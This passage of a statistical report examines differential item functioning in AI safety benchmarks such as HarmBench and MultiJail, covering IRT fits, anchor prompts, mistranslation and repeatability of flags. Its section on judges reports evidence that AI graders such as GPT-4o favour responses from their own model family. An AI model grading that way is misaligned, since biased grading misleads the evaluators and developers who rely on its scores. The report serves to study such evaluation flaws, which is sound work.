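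A follow-up analysis supports the same conclusion. When the researchers dropped the copyright items, a two-parameter model with one ability reached a log-loss of 0.293 on the remaining items. Using that model for those items and predicting a probability of 0.5 for every copyright item would give an overall log-loss of about 0.39, well below 0.470. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues saw the same symptom in their own data when a four-parameter model fitted worse than the three-parameter model it contained, and they attributed it to an optimisation failure.

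Stewart and colleagues' main comparison is between a model with three abilities and the best single-ability model, the three-parameter model at 0.322, so it does not rely on the 0.470. The three-ability model did better on all five selections, from every random starting point. The improvement between the two Rasch models is about the same size, from 0.330 to 0.263.

A single ability per system still explains much of the leaderboard data. Stanford AIMS fitted a Rasch model to the same data, and in 92% of cases the model gave a randomly chosen hidden pass a higher probability of passing than a randomly chosen hidden fail. This result is compatible with DIF, because the Rasch model can rank most responses correctly and still mispredict one developer's results on a few dozen items.

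Copyright items account for most of the departure from a single ability. In the three-ability model, standard and contextual ability correlate at 0.785, while copyright ability correlates at only 0.451 with standard ability and 0.603 with contextual ability. Stewart and colleagues suggest that a system's copyright result depends mostly on which texts it memorised in training. A system that never memorised a song's lyrics can't reproduce them, so it passes without refusing. Among the other items, separating standard from contextual requests improved the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278, though it helped on all five selections.

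The study's remaining evidence is weaker. The correlations between items contain more strong patterns than random data with the same pass rates would, but related systems that make the same mistakes can also produce such patterns, as can wide differences in item difficulty. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues obtained up to 22 dimensions from a similar check on eight benchmarks, but dismissed the number because these checks count too many dimensions when there are far fewer systems than items.

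### The flags

The table shows how many items each analysis flagged. In each pair, the Mantel-Haenszel count comes first and the logistic count second.

| Systems matched on | Items | Expected by chance at the item-level cutoff | OpenAI–Anthropic, item-level | OpenAI–Anthropic, family-wise | Closed–open, item-level | Closed–open, family-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall ability | 398 | 20 | 94 / 102 | 13 / 17 | 41 / 51 | 0 / 0 |
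| Standard ability | 199 | 10 | 27 / 25 | 0 / 2 | 13 / 12 | 0 / 0 |
| Contextual ability | 99 | 5 | 16 / 15 | 1 / 0 | 8 / 8 | 0 / 0 |
| Copyright ability | 100 | 5 | 7 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 16 / 15 | 0 / 0 |
| The three separate abilities together | 398 | 20 | 50 / 46 | 1 / 2 | 37 / 35 | 0 / 0 |

With separate scores, the Mantel-Haenszel test still flags 50 items at the item-level cutoff, where chance would produce about 20. Separate scores removed 44 of the roughly 74 excess flags, or about 60%. The improvement looks larger in the family-wise counts, where the problem appears nearly gone.

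The remaining excess is in the harmful requests. Among the copyright items, the developer comparison produced seven flags, where chance would produce five. When closed systems are compared with open ones, copyright instead has the largest excess, with 16 Mantel-Haenszel flags. In that comparison, separate scores reduce the Mantel-Haenszel total only from 41 to 37, though the logistic total falls from 51 to 35. Perhaps systems differ in which texts they have memorised, in ways that a single copyright ability can't capture.

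Stewart and colleagues also matched systems within each of the seven subjects. This left two Mantel-Haenszel flags and four logistic flags among the 67 cybercrime items, and one logistic flag in misinformation. Each subject has its own family-wise cutoff, so the overall chance of at least one false flag is higher than 5%. It would be about 30% across seven independent subjects, and 14% across the three types of item.

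### How mixed behaviours produce flags

The mixture explanation works like the earlier example of harmful and harmless requests, with copyright items in place of the harmless ones. Suppose the first developer's typical system passes 290 of the 298 harmful requests and 60 of the 100 copyright items, while the second's passes 260 and 90. Both systems pass 350 items, but the second has six times the first's odds of passing a copyright item, and the first has about five times the second's odds of passing a harmful request.

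To put this more generally, let $\theta$ be the ability used for matching and $\eta$ another ability that an item depends on. Suppose that within each group, $\eta$ rises on average by $\beta$ for every unit of $\theta$. Bars denote group averages. Systems from groups A and B with the same $\theta$ then differ in $\eta$ by an average of

$$(\bar\eta_A-\bar\eta_B)-\beta\,(\bar\theta_A-\bar\theta_B)$$

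Multiplying this by the item's discrimination on $\eta$ gives approximately the apparent DIF. OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems have almost the same average pass rate, so the second term is probably small and any difference in copyright ability would show up nearly in full in the apparent DIF. In a comparison of closed and open systems, both terms could be large and cancel. If closed systems were ahead by 2 logits on $\theta$ and 1 logit on $\eta$, with $\beta=0.5$, the apparent DIF would be zero.

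Someone could test this explanation with the published code. If the mixture caused the 13 flags, those on copyright items should mostly favour one developer and those on harmful requests the other. If flags within one type of item favour different developers, they would need a different explanation. A simpler check is to leave out the copyright items and match on one ability for the remaining 298. Many of the flags should then disappear, because copyright accounts for most of the departure from a single ability.

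### Three other reasons for flags to disappear

Splitting the evaluation can reduce statistical power, because shorter tests measure ability less precisely and the bands can become lopsided. If all of Anthropic's systems fell into the top band for copyright, for example, the other two bands would contain only OpenAI systems and contribute nothing to the odds ratio. However, the same number of systems would still answer each item, and the family-wise cutoff should become easier to reach because it covers fewer items.

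The item-level counts are evidence against lost power as the whole explanation, but they don't rule it out. They fell by about half, while the family-wise flags fell by more than 90%, so some items may have dropped just below the stricter cutoff without becoming fair. An analyst could measure the effect of lost power by repeating the analysis with the 398 items randomly divided into sets of 199, 99 and 100, which would match the real sets in size but still mix the behaviours. If the flags disappeared there too, their disappearance from the real analysis couldn't be attributed to separating the behaviours.

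Suppose Anthropic had trained its systems especially carefully on cybercrime, so that each cybercrime item was one logit easier for them. An analyst who matches on cybercrime ability would estimate that Anthropic's systems are one logit better and find no DIF in any item. This is the anchor problem from the start of the report, within a single subject. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge this and say their results don't rule out real differences between the developers.

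This possibility and the mixture explanation describe nearly the same facts, since in both the developers' systems differ across a whole type of request. Whether to call the resulting flags an artefact depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An evaluator looking for badly written items can discard the flags, because nothing is wrong with any single prompt. But the flags matter if the overall score is read as a measure of safety, because two systems with the same score would carry different risks. Matching systems on items from outside the subject would help identify this kind of difference. If cybercrime items favour one developer when systems are matched on all the other standard items, the difference covers the subject as a whole.

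The simulation may be poor because it treats the estimated abilities as the true ones. It can therefore miss errors in the bands, which can create apparent DIF in the real data. Stewart and colleagues use the two-parameter model as their main model, so the single-score analysis presumably rests on the fit with the log-loss of 0.470. That fit would supply both the abilities that sort systems into bands and the probabilities that generate the simulated matrices.

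Wrong probabilities also distort the cutoffs. If 85% of each developer's systems passed a fair item but the fitted model estimated 70%, the simulated matrices would contain too many failures. Their log odds ratios would vary too little, with a standard error of about 0.81 instead of 1.04, so the item would exceed its 5% cutoff about 13% of the time. An error in the other direction would make the cutoff too high and hide real DIF.

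The closed–open comparison provides some evidence that the simulation was not inaccurate enough to produce 13 flags by itself. That comparison used the same overall ability, and its groups differ far more in average safety, which should make matching errors more damaging. Yet it produced no family-wise flags, although it produced two to two and a half times the expected number of item-level flags, so a milder distortion remains possible.

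The poor fit also weakens the study's central comparison. Switching from one score to three changed what the systems were matched on, but it also replaced a failed fit with a good one, so either change could explain the drop from 13 flags to one. Repeating the single-score analysis with the one-ability Rasch model, which fits much better and needs no new data, would separate the two explanations. If about 13 flags remained, the case for mixed behaviours would be considerably stronger. The predictions support the claim that HarmBench measures more than one thing, but the drop in flags is weaker evidence for that claim than it appears.

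### Related systems on both sides

Systems with the same ability answer independently in the invented matrices, but real systems from one developer do not. The OpenAI group includes three releases of GPT-3.5 Turbo, three sizes of GPT-4.1 and three sizes of GPT-5. Anthropic's 11 entries cover only nine models, because Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 each appear with and without extended thinking. Stewart and colleagues warn that this clustering may have inflated the number of developer flags under the single score.

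Suppose only the four Claude 4 entries fail an item. If the entries were independent and ability played no role, the chance that all four failures came from Anthropic models would be 0.9%. Counting each model once leaves two failures among 30 systems, and the chance rises to 8%. If Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 fail because of a decision that shaped both, there is in effect one failure, and the chance is 28%.

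Dependence within small groups of related systems could plausibly explain the 50 items flagged under separate scores, but probably not the 94 flagged under a single score. A rough calculation with the normal curve shows that 398 fair items would produce about 50 flags at the 5% level if the true variance of the log odds ratios were 1.6 times the simulated variance. By the effective-sample-size formula, groups of three related systems would increase the variance that much if their answers to an item had a fairly weak correlation, about 0.3, after accounting for ability. Producing 94 flags would take 2.7 times the variance and a correlation near 0.9.

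Shared ancestry is no obstacle to a claim only about these systems. The main doubt there is whether they would get the same results again, which depends heavily on the scoring. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeated two other benchmarks, a system's results changed on a median of 2.8% of items if a classifier graded the responses, but on 25% if a similarity score had to cross a threshold. HarmBench also sets a threshold by requiring top marks from both judges, and borderline responses could easily fall on either side of it.

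A claim about the developer's next model needs evidence from separate training decisions, and the study covers fewer separate training decisions than systems. The failures may also be concentrated in old systems. Kaiyom and colleagues reported that in HELM Safety's first release, one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had an average HarmBench score of 0.63, while Claude 3 Haiku had 0.91. By late 2025, GPT-5 had reached 0.98, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025). These averages are more lenient than the strict pass rates, but the trend is clear. An item could look hard for OpenAI's systems mainly because three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo failed it, and those failures would be almost no evidence about a system trained today.

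An evaluator could write down the 13 flagged items and the developer that each one favours, then check whether the pattern recurs in systems released since the audit. The leaderboard will probably not supply the data. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* says that the project entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, and systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark* adds that the centre plans no new evaluations for the official leaderboards. The software remains public, so others could run the test.

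### Could the judges have created the flags?

One of the two judges, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, is also one of the 21 OpenAI systems. This could affect the comparison if it grades OpenAI's responses more generously than Anthropic's. Stewart and colleagues list the judges' possible biases among the study's limitations, and did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original classifier.

There is evidence that GPT-4o favours OpenAI's models on ordinary tasks. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) collected responses from nine models to 596 prompts and had both people and the models rate them. They then estimated how much higher a judge rates its own responses, or those of other models in its family, than other responses with the same human rating. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured both their own responses and those of their families. But the researchers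 avoided potentially harmful prompts, so these ratings concern qualities such as completeness and helpfulness. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which studied judges that also grade images, found that GPT-4o's preference for its own output was relatively low.

Measuring such favouritism is difficult because a judge may rate its own family's responses highly because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for others can therefore be misleading. In the study, models from four families judged pairs of responses. The Qwen judge preferred its own family's responses by 16 percentage points over those from other families, while the Yi judge showed no preference for its own. But all the judges tended to favour Qwen's responses and disfavour Yi's. When the researchers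 compared different judges on the same responses, Qwen and Yi each got 7.6 points more support from their own judge than from the others. Across the four families, this effect ranged from 3.4 points for Llama 3.1 to 8.4 for Gemma.

*CAREBench* (2026), a test of risks to children, provides the closest evidence on safety grading. It found no strong sign that judges were lenient towards their own model family, based on whether they gave that family a lower failure rate than other families. Awuni and colleagues found this kind of comparison unreliable. If a judge's own family was less safe than the others, its higher true failure rate could have hidden a real preference for it.

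Even a real preference would produce DIF only if the judge's generosity or severity varied between items, because equal generosity on every item would only raise a developer's estimated ability. It could vary on requests where systems often decline but add related information, because the judge has to decide whether the addition is harmful. If every Claude system adds the same kind of explanation on such an item and GPT-4o gives it four points out of five, all the Claude systems fail that item.

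A response passes only if GPT-4o and Llama both give it top marks. This limits the effect of favouritism by GPT-4o, but a harsh grade from either judge is still enough to fail a response.

A general judge preference of the size Awuni and colleagues found would be too small to cause family-wise flags. If a similar effect raised OpenAI's pass rates by 3 to 8 percentage points, it would change about one or two of the 21 results on an item, whereas a flag in the permutation test above took seven or 15 one-sided failures. Judges could cause such a flag only by repeatedly misgrading a type of response that one developer's systems give to that item. Smaller effects could still add to the item-level excess.

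The flags' disappearance under separate scores doesn't rule out judge bias either. If GPT-4o were harsh on Anthropic's copyright answers in general, matching on copyright ability would absorb that harshness just as it absorbs a real difference in behaviour. Hiding the systems' names would probably not solve the problem. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, hiding the models' identities removed only about 8% of the judges' bias towards their own answers.

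A more promising check is to compare the two judges' scores on the same responses. Suppose that, on a flagged item, GPT-4o gives OpenAI's responses an average of 0.95 and Anthropic's 0.85, while Llama gives both 0.90. The gap between the developers then appears only in GPT-4o's scores, and someone should read the responses to see which judge is right. If both judges' scores show the same gap, bias in GPT-4o towards OpenAI is an unlikely cause, although both judges could still be biased against one developer's style. Having people grade the responses to the 13 flagged items would address that too, but with 32 systems it would mean reading 416 responses.

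## The same safety prompts in ten languages

The HarmBench study compared OpenAI systems with Anthropic systems, so one unusual system could look like a difference between developers. A comparison between languages can use the same systems in each language. A 2026 study did this with MultiJail, a set of 315 English safety prompts with translations into Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Italian, Javanese, Korean, Swahili, Thai and Vietnamese. It looked for prompts that are harder to handle safely in one language than the general effect of that language would predict.

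The researchers tested 16 models from five developers: six from Google, four from xAI, three from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and one from DeepSeek. They ran most of the models with four combinations of sampling settings, which control how random the word choice is, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language, giving about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded the responses, and the researchers converted its grades to "safe" or "unsafe".

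### Every system in every group

A model that refuses often does so in both English and Thai, so its general caution cancels out when the two languages are compared. An unusual reaction to one prompt in one language remains. If Gemini 2.5 Flash mishandles a prompt only in Thai, its preview version and every configuration of both probably will too, so many independent models are still needed to show that the prompt is at fault.

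The 61 configurations provide about 16 independent estimates of ability. The correlation between the estimated abilities of two configurations of the same model was 0.997. With 3.8 configurations per model on average, the effective-sample-size formula used for the chatbot runs gives

$$\frac{61}{1+2.8\times0.997}\approx16$$

Individual answers varied more than this. Agreement between configurations of one model ranged from 0.48 to 0.76, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The extra configurations therefore work much like extra runs.

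Even 16 overstates the number of distinct systems, because some are variants of the same model. Google's six models include Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lite version, and a preview of each, and xAI's four are two models, each in versions with and without reasoning.

### A gap for each prompt in each language

The researchers extended the two-parameter IRT model so that a prompt's difficulty can change with the language. The chance that system $i$ responds safely to prompt $j$ in language $L$ is

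$$P(Y_{ijL}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i+u_{iL}-b_j-\gamma_L-\tau_{jL})}}$$

- $\theta_i$ is the system's ability, its tendency to respond safely in English.
- $u_{iL}$ is the change in that system's ability when it works in language $L$.
- $b_j$ is the prompt's hardness in English, and $a_j$ is its discrimination.
- $\gamma_L$ is the language difficulty, which applies to all prompts.
- $\tau_{jL}$ is the gap that remains for this prompt in this language. This is the DIF.

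English is the reference language, so $u$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are all zero there. With a discrimination of 1, a system two logits above a prompt's hardness responds safely 88% of the time in English. A language difficulty of 0.3 would lower this to 85%, and a gap of 0.46, the median size in the study, would lower it further to 78%.

This equation also has the anchor problem, because the data can't show whether Swahili is harder in general or whether many prompts happen to be harder in Swahili.

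There is a similar ambiguity between language difficulty and ability. If every system's ability in Swahili and the difficulty of Swahili both rise by 0.3, nothing observable changes. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, call matching on ability "ill-defined" when the groups are languages, because language itself affects how well models perform. This second ambiguity does not change the gaps, so it affects statements about languages but not DIF.

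### Forty anchor prompts and a sparsity prior

To fix the scale, the researchers chose 40 prompts as anchors and held their gaps close to zero in every language. They used *Lord's chi-square*, which compares an item's estimated parameters in two groups and takes the uncertainty of both estimates into account. For difficulty alone it is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(\hat b_{1}-\hat b_{2})^2}{s_1^2+s_2^2}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard errors. The full version also includes discrimination. A prompt with a low value in all nine comparisons with English is a candidate for an anchor.

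The researchers tried the standard procedures first. Purification left no anchors once they had excluded prompts that the systems almost always or almost never handled safely, because most prompts shifted in at least one of the nine languages. Without that exclusion, the anchors covered too narrow a range of difficulty. The correlation between estimated language difficulties and average gaps then had an absolute value of 0.943, so the model barely separated the two. The researchers settled for relatively stable anchors.

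For the other 275 prompts they used a *horseshoe prior*, which assumes that most gaps are near zero and a few are large:

$$\tau_{jL}\sim N(0,\;s^2w_{jL}^2)$$

The common scale $s$ pulls all the gaps towards zero, but each gap also has its own scale $w_{jL}$, drawn from a long-tailed distribution, which can be very large. As a result, small gaps shrink almost to zero while large ones hardly change. This suits safety prompts better than the bell-curve prior discussed earlier, which would shrink a broken item's gap along with the rest.

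In this study, however, the choice of prior made little visible difference. The correlation between language difficulty and average gap was 0.081 with the horseshoe prior and −0.191 with a bell-curve prior. The researchers took the correlation closer to zero as a sign of better separation, but with only nine languages, chance could easily produce a difference that size.

### What a rank correlation of 0.36 supports

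Lord's chi-square needs the two groups to be on a common scale, yet the researchers used it to choose the anchors that create that scale. They checked for this circularity with two methods that match on total scores instead. The ranking by Lord's statistic correlated at 0.36 with the ranking by logistic regression (158 prompts) and at 0.24 with the ranking by Mantel-Haenszel (157 prompts).

Both correlations are too large to be chance, but they only weakly support any particular anchor. If the rankings relate to each other like two normally distributed measurements, about 17 of the 40 prompts with the lowest Lord's statistic would also be among the 40 lowest by logistic regression, and about 14 would be among the 40 lowest by Mantel-Haenszel. Random selection would give ten. An evaluator who had started from another method would probably have chosen mostly different anchors.

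The researchers also compared the anchors with the other candidate prompts directly.

| Measure | Anchors | Other candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic chi-square, median | 20.0 | 51.8 |
| Logistic gain in $R^2$, median | 0.056 | 0.063 |
| Languages with non-uniform DIF, average of nine | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| Mantel-Haenszel chi-square, median | 15.7 | 32.1 |
| Mantel-Haenszel effect size in delta units, median | 3.94 | 2.94 |

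The anchors have much lower chi-squares than the other prompts, but their effect sizes are almost the same on one measure and larger on the other. A chi-square grows with the size of an effect and the precision of its estimate, so a prompt can have a low chi-square because its effect is small or because the estimate is imprecise. Dividing the median Mantel-Haenszel effect by the square root of the median chi-square gives a rough standard error of 1.0 delta units for the anchors and 0.5 for the other prompts.

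The researchers attribute the anchors' larger Mantel-Haenszel effects to unstable estimates, which is plausible. But if the anchors' estimates are noisier, this may also explain their low chi-squares, and the procedure may have partly selected prompts whose gaps are hard to measure. Choosing anchors with small estimated gaps and narrow confidence intervals would avoid this.

### Why Mantel-Haenszel broke down

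The Mantel-Haenszel calculation could not produce an odds ratio for about 32% of the combinations of prompt and language, and for 37% of those involving anchors, because ability bands were empty or nearly empty. At least 86% of responses were safe in every harm category. If all the systems in a band respond safely in both languages, the band adds nothing to the numerator or denominator of the odds ratio. If this happens in every band, the ratio is zero divided by zero.

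Adding more configurations of the same models doesn't solve this problem, because it fills the bands with more of the same safe responses. The missing results also aren't a random sample and are probably concentrated among prompts that nearly every system handles safely, which the check cannot assess.

Where the calculation worked, the ETS effect-size categories were useless because nearly all the prompts fell into category C, "large". The researchers had given each prompt the category of its most extreme language. They attribute the result to thresholds designed for small effects. The general difficulty of a language was as much as 0.7 logits, or 1.6 delta units, which exceeds the boundary for category C if the matching fails to remove it.

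Classifying each prompt by its worst result across nine languages would also push prompts into category C. Suppose a prompt has no DIF and each log odds ratio has a standard error of 0.5 logits. Each language then has about a 20% chance of crossing the boundary by chance alone. If the nine results were independent, at least one would cross it 87% of the time. The full ETS rule, which also requires statistical significance, would prevent most of these errors.

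### Planting faults to test the anchors

The researchers also simulated responses for 61 configurations, 315 prompts, ten languages and ten runs, using realistic values for hardness and ability. They gave some prompts a gap and left the rest fair, then ran their anchor selection and counted how many of the 40 anchors were faulty.

The simulations varied the share of faulty prompts and the direction of their difficulty gaps. In the balanced version, half of the faulty prompts were harder in translation and half were easier, by 0.46 logits. In the one-sided version, all were harder by 0.46 logits. In the realistic version, the gaps came from the study's own estimates, 59% of which were positive. The table shows the average share of faulty anchors over 300 simulations of each kind.

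| Faulty prompts | Random choice of anchors | Balanced | Realistic | One-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 25% | 0.9% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| 40% | 40% | 2.4% | 17.3% | 33.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 4.2% | 27.0% | 60.4% |

The method works almost perfectly when the gaps balance out, but when they all go in the same direction, it does little better than random choice with 40% of the prompts moved and worse with 50%, because we can't tell from the data which half moved. Wallin and Huang list widespread DIF without known anchors among the field's open problems.

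Translated tests may well be in this difficult range. Dhar and colleagues tested about a hundred models on MGSM, a set of mathematics problems in 11 languages, and a similar number on Global MMLU, a set of knowledge questions in seven. They used as anchors the quarter of the items whose difficulty rank changed least between languages. After correcting for multiple testing, they found significant DIF relative to English in an average of 48.3% of the other MGSM items and 31.8% of the other Global MMLU items. These benchmarks measure capability, and safety prompts may behave differently, but the figures suggest that it is optimistic to assume only a small minority of items are faulty.

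The simulation was also easier than the real data because it drew an independent ability for each of the 61 configurations and gave related models no shared response patterns on particular prompts. The real data have 16 models in five families, so the true share of faulty anchors could be higher than in the table. The researchers call the realistic version a check of self-consistency because its gaps come from an analysis that already relied on the chosen anchors.

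The simulation also indicates how far to trust a flag. The researchers flagged a prompt if its chi-square was significant at the 5% level and its difficulty differed by more than 0.5 logits. This rule caught 32% to 40% of the faulty prompts and flagged about 11% of the fair ones. If a quarter of the 315 prompts were faulty, it would flag roughly 28 faulty prompts and 26 fair ones in each language. The planted gaps were slightly smaller than the 0.5 threshold, so the rule would catch a greater share of larger faults, but it would still flag as many fair prompts.

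### Do the gaps hold for other models?

The researchers repeated the analysis with one configuration of each of the 16 base models. The rank correlation with the original order was 0.993, and no model moved by more than one place. English was the least safe language for six of the 16 models (37.5%), compared with 22 of the 61 configurations (36.1%).

This shows that the extra configurations did not distort the averages, but also that they added little. If the 16 models were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share of models that are least safe in English would run from 15% to 65%. The refit is less informative about DIF, because agreement in model rankings does not show whether the same prompts had large gaps.

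The gaps are stable for these models. When the researchers split the responses in half, the gap estimates from the two halves had a correlation of 0.904, and 90 of the 100 largest gaps stayed in the top 100 after a change of random seed. A test on new models has to leave out a whole developer, so in a separate analysis the researchers fitted the statistical model to four developers' responses and predicted the fifth's. They measured success by the chance that a safe response gets a higher predicted probability of being safe than an unsafe one.

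Including the gaps raised this figure from 0.807 to 0.834 on average, with an increase for all five developers. When the researchers hid random responses instead, including the gaps raised it from 0.887 to 0.939. About half of the gain therefore carried over to a developer left out of the model's fitting data. This is the study's best evidence that some of the DIF comes from the prompts rather than from one family of models, though it rests on only five developers. A simple table of how often the other four developers' models responded safely to each prompt in each language scored higher, at 0.863. The IRT model had no data for placing the missing developer on the ability scale.

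### Mistranslation and other causes

Native speakers rated all 945 Bengali, Chinese and Thai translations of the 315 prompts from 1 (unintelligible) to 5 (excellent). They gave 40 translations a 1 or a 2 and found notable problems in another 66. In some of the worst cases, a slang term for a crime was translated as an innocent everyday phrase, so the translated prompt was no longer a harmful request.

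Six of these 40 poor translations were among the 50 largest gaps, compared with about two expected by chance. If the translations were independent, six or more would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The six come from only four English prompts, which weakens the statistical evidence, but native speakers identified the faults in the text itself. An evaluator could check whether the faults caused the gaps by correcting the translations and rerunning the prompts.

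Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the gaps, but mistranslation could still be a serious fault where it occurs. Poor translations had an average gap of 0.58 logits and good ones 0.13. Only one translation in 24 was poor, so the correlation between quality and gap could not be much more than 0.1 even if bad translation caused the entire difference.

Looking for large gaps is also a poor way to find bad translations, since 34 of the 40 were outside the top 50. An evaluator who wants to catch mistranslations should have native speakers read all the prompts, or at least more than the flagged ones.

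One prompt about theft accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps, each in a different language. Native speakers found a severe mistranslation in the Bengali version, but the Thai version, with a gap of 7.9 logits, is not among the six severe mistranslations. When a prompt is much harder than expected in nearly every other language, the English version may be the unusual one. The English slang in this prompt may make the criminal intent so obvious that almost every system refuses, while plainer wording in the other languages leaves more doubt.

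The Bengali version had become harmless, yet GPT-5.2 graded 57% of the responses to it as unsafe. Either many systems inferred the original, harmful meaning, or GPT-5.2 inferred it when grading. In the second case, GPT-5.2 penalised systems for answering a harmless question.

This prompt also affects the study's claim that large gaps cluster in physical crimes such as theft. Among the 100 largest gaps, theft has the highest average of any category, 4.02 logits over 18 combinations of prompt and language. At least eight of those combinations use this prompt. The other ten average about 2.1 logits, which would move theft from the top of the categories to near the bottom.

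The choice of reference language affects which prompts show the largest gaps. The researchers refitted the model with each of the other nine languages as the reference instead of English and compared the resulting lists of the 100 largest gaps. Two lists shared about 55 entries on average, far more than expected by chance, but an evaluator working down the list would still review many different prompts depending on the reference.

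Cultural differences may explain some gaps where the translation is good. Native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated prompts whose gaps were among the 50 largest. They judged 12 to have a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to an American institution that means little elsewhere, or wording that sounds less threatening in the other language. They did not examine prompts with small gaps for comparison, so such mismatches may be just as common among those prompts. The researchers treat culture only as a plausible contributor.

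They also had Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro regrade 9,450 responses to check whether the gaps came from the judge. Disagreement among the three judges had a correlation of only 0.097 with the size of the gap, which the researchers call negligible. But the judges disagreed on 17.7% of the responses to prompts with the 100 largest gaps, compared with 9.8% of the rest, and this difference matters more to an evaluator who will act on the largest gaps. Judge error could therefore explain some of the flags, though probably not most of them. This check would not detect mistakes that all three judges share.

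Some faults produce no gap. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English prompts as benign or mostly harmless, and these ratings were unrelated to the gaps.

### One safety dimension or several

The researchers grouped the prompts into 18 categories of harm and found that models that were safe in one category tended to be safe in the others. They concluded that a single dimension accounts for most of the differences in safety. This appears to contradict the HarmBench study, in which three abilities predicted hidden responses better than one did.

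Much of the conflict comes from copyright, which accounted for most of HarmBench's departure from one dimension and is not a category in MultiJail. Stewart and colleagues report that abilities in HarmBench's other subject categories were often correlated at about 0.65 to 0.85, as a strong common dimension would produce. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three factors, but they used a wider range of tests, including tests of truthfulness and the refusal of harmless requests.

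The studies also grouped prompts differently. The HarmBench study separated direct requests from those inside a longer scenario, while the MultiJail study grouped them by subject. If systems differ in how they handle long scenarios, and every subject contains a similar mix of both kinds of request, averaging by subject would hide the difference.

The choice of models may also have contributed. One Grok configuration gave unsafe responses about 28% of the time, compared with 3% for a DeepSeek configuration. If a few models are much less safe than the others in every category, all the categories will be strongly correlated, even if the safer models have different strengths. Sixteen models are too few to rule this out. Repeating the analysis without xAI's models would show how much the single dimension depends on them.

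## Whether flags repeat when there are thousands of models

If a flag reflects something about the item itself, the same analysis should flag that item again in a second set of models from the same families. None of the safety studies so far had enough systems to repeat its DIF analysis this way. Zheng and Yang (2026) did so for five benchmarks in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, with 1,823 to 5,000 open models on each.

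MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro test academic knowledge, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) tests reasoning, and HellaSwag and WinoGrande test common sense. None of them is a safety benchmark. A model passes an item by answering it correctly, so the results don't involve refusal policies or AI judges, two likely sources of DIF in safety evaluations.

The responses come from *RouterEval* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test results for more than 8,500 models. Huang and colleagues describe most of these models as relatively small and far less capable than commercial models such as GPT-4. So many exist because anyone can download an open model, train it further and upload the result under a new name.

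Zheng and Yang used the models' names to assign them to five families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi. They kept at most five models per family from each uploader, then divided the uploaders into two halves, so that no uploader had models in both.

### Separating family effects from ability

The researchers assumed that models differ in many abilities. They approximated the response matrix with a limited number of patterns, using singular value decomposition, a standard technique. For example, one pattern might separate models that are good at arithmetic from the rest. Each pattern gives every model a position and every item a weight, and together the positions and weights predict which items a model passes. The calculation does not use the family labels.

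To choose the number of patterns, they fitted patterns to the models from three quarters of the uploaders in a half. They used half of the items to place the remaining models on those patterns, then predicted those models' answers to the other items. They kept the smallest number of patterns that predicted about as well as the best number. The number they kept ranged from 8 for WinoGrande to 128 for BBH and MMLU.

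They then estimated what the patterns left unexplained. The log odds that model $i$, from family $g$, passes item $j$ are

$$\ln\frac{P(Y_{ij}=1)}{1-P(Y_{ij}=1)}=\eta_{ij}+c_j+\delta_{jg}$$

where $\eta_{ij}$ is the contribution of the patterns, $c_j$ is the item's easiness and $\delta_{jg}$ is the family effect. The five family effects on an item add up to zero, and the gap between the largest and the smallest measures the item's DIF. If the effects are 0.4, 0.1, 0, −0.2 and −0.3 logits, the item's DIF is 0.7.

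This adjustment can remove too much or too little. If Qwen models are unusually good at one kind of mathematics item, one of the 128 patterns may capture that advantage even without family labels, and the advantage will then disappear from the family effects. But in five of the ten fits, the largest number of patterns the researchers could try gave the best predictions, so some differences in ability probably remain in the family effects.

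### How many family effects repeated

Zheng and Yang estimated the family effects separately in each half and compared them among items of the same subject and similar easiness. The last column of the table is the product of the two columns before it, and gives the share of items in the top 20% for DIF in one half that were also in the top 20% in the other half and favoured the same family both times.

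| Benchmark | Correlation of family effects | Overlap of the top 20% | Same favoured family, among overlapping items | Repeated with the same family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.407 | 31.5% | 56.4% | 18% |
| BBH | 0.589 | 36.1% | 72.5% | 26% |
| MMLU | 0.501 | 38.5% | 71.9% | 28% |
| HellaSwag | 0.308 | 37.4% | 44.3% | 17% |
| WinoGrande | 0.465 | 38.5% | 66.0% | 25% |

The family effects are clearly more than noise. Two unrelated halves would have a correlation of about zero and an overlap of 20%, and 500 random shuffles of the items never produced values as high as the real ones. But even with this many models, more than 60% of the items with the most DIF in one half were not among those with the most DIF in the other. Only 17% to 28% repeated with the same family favoured, although unrelated halves would give about 4% if each family were favoured equally often.

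These figures somewhat understate how stable the effects are, because an item that drops from the top 19% to the top 21% counts as a failure to repeat. Using all the models together would also give better estimates, with a reliability between 0.47 and 0.74 by the usual formula for combining two halves of a test.

The figures may be too favourable because the halves are not fully independent. Two uploaders can fine-tune the same Llama model, and the resulting models can end up in different halves. Putting whole generations of a model family into different halves would be a harder test.

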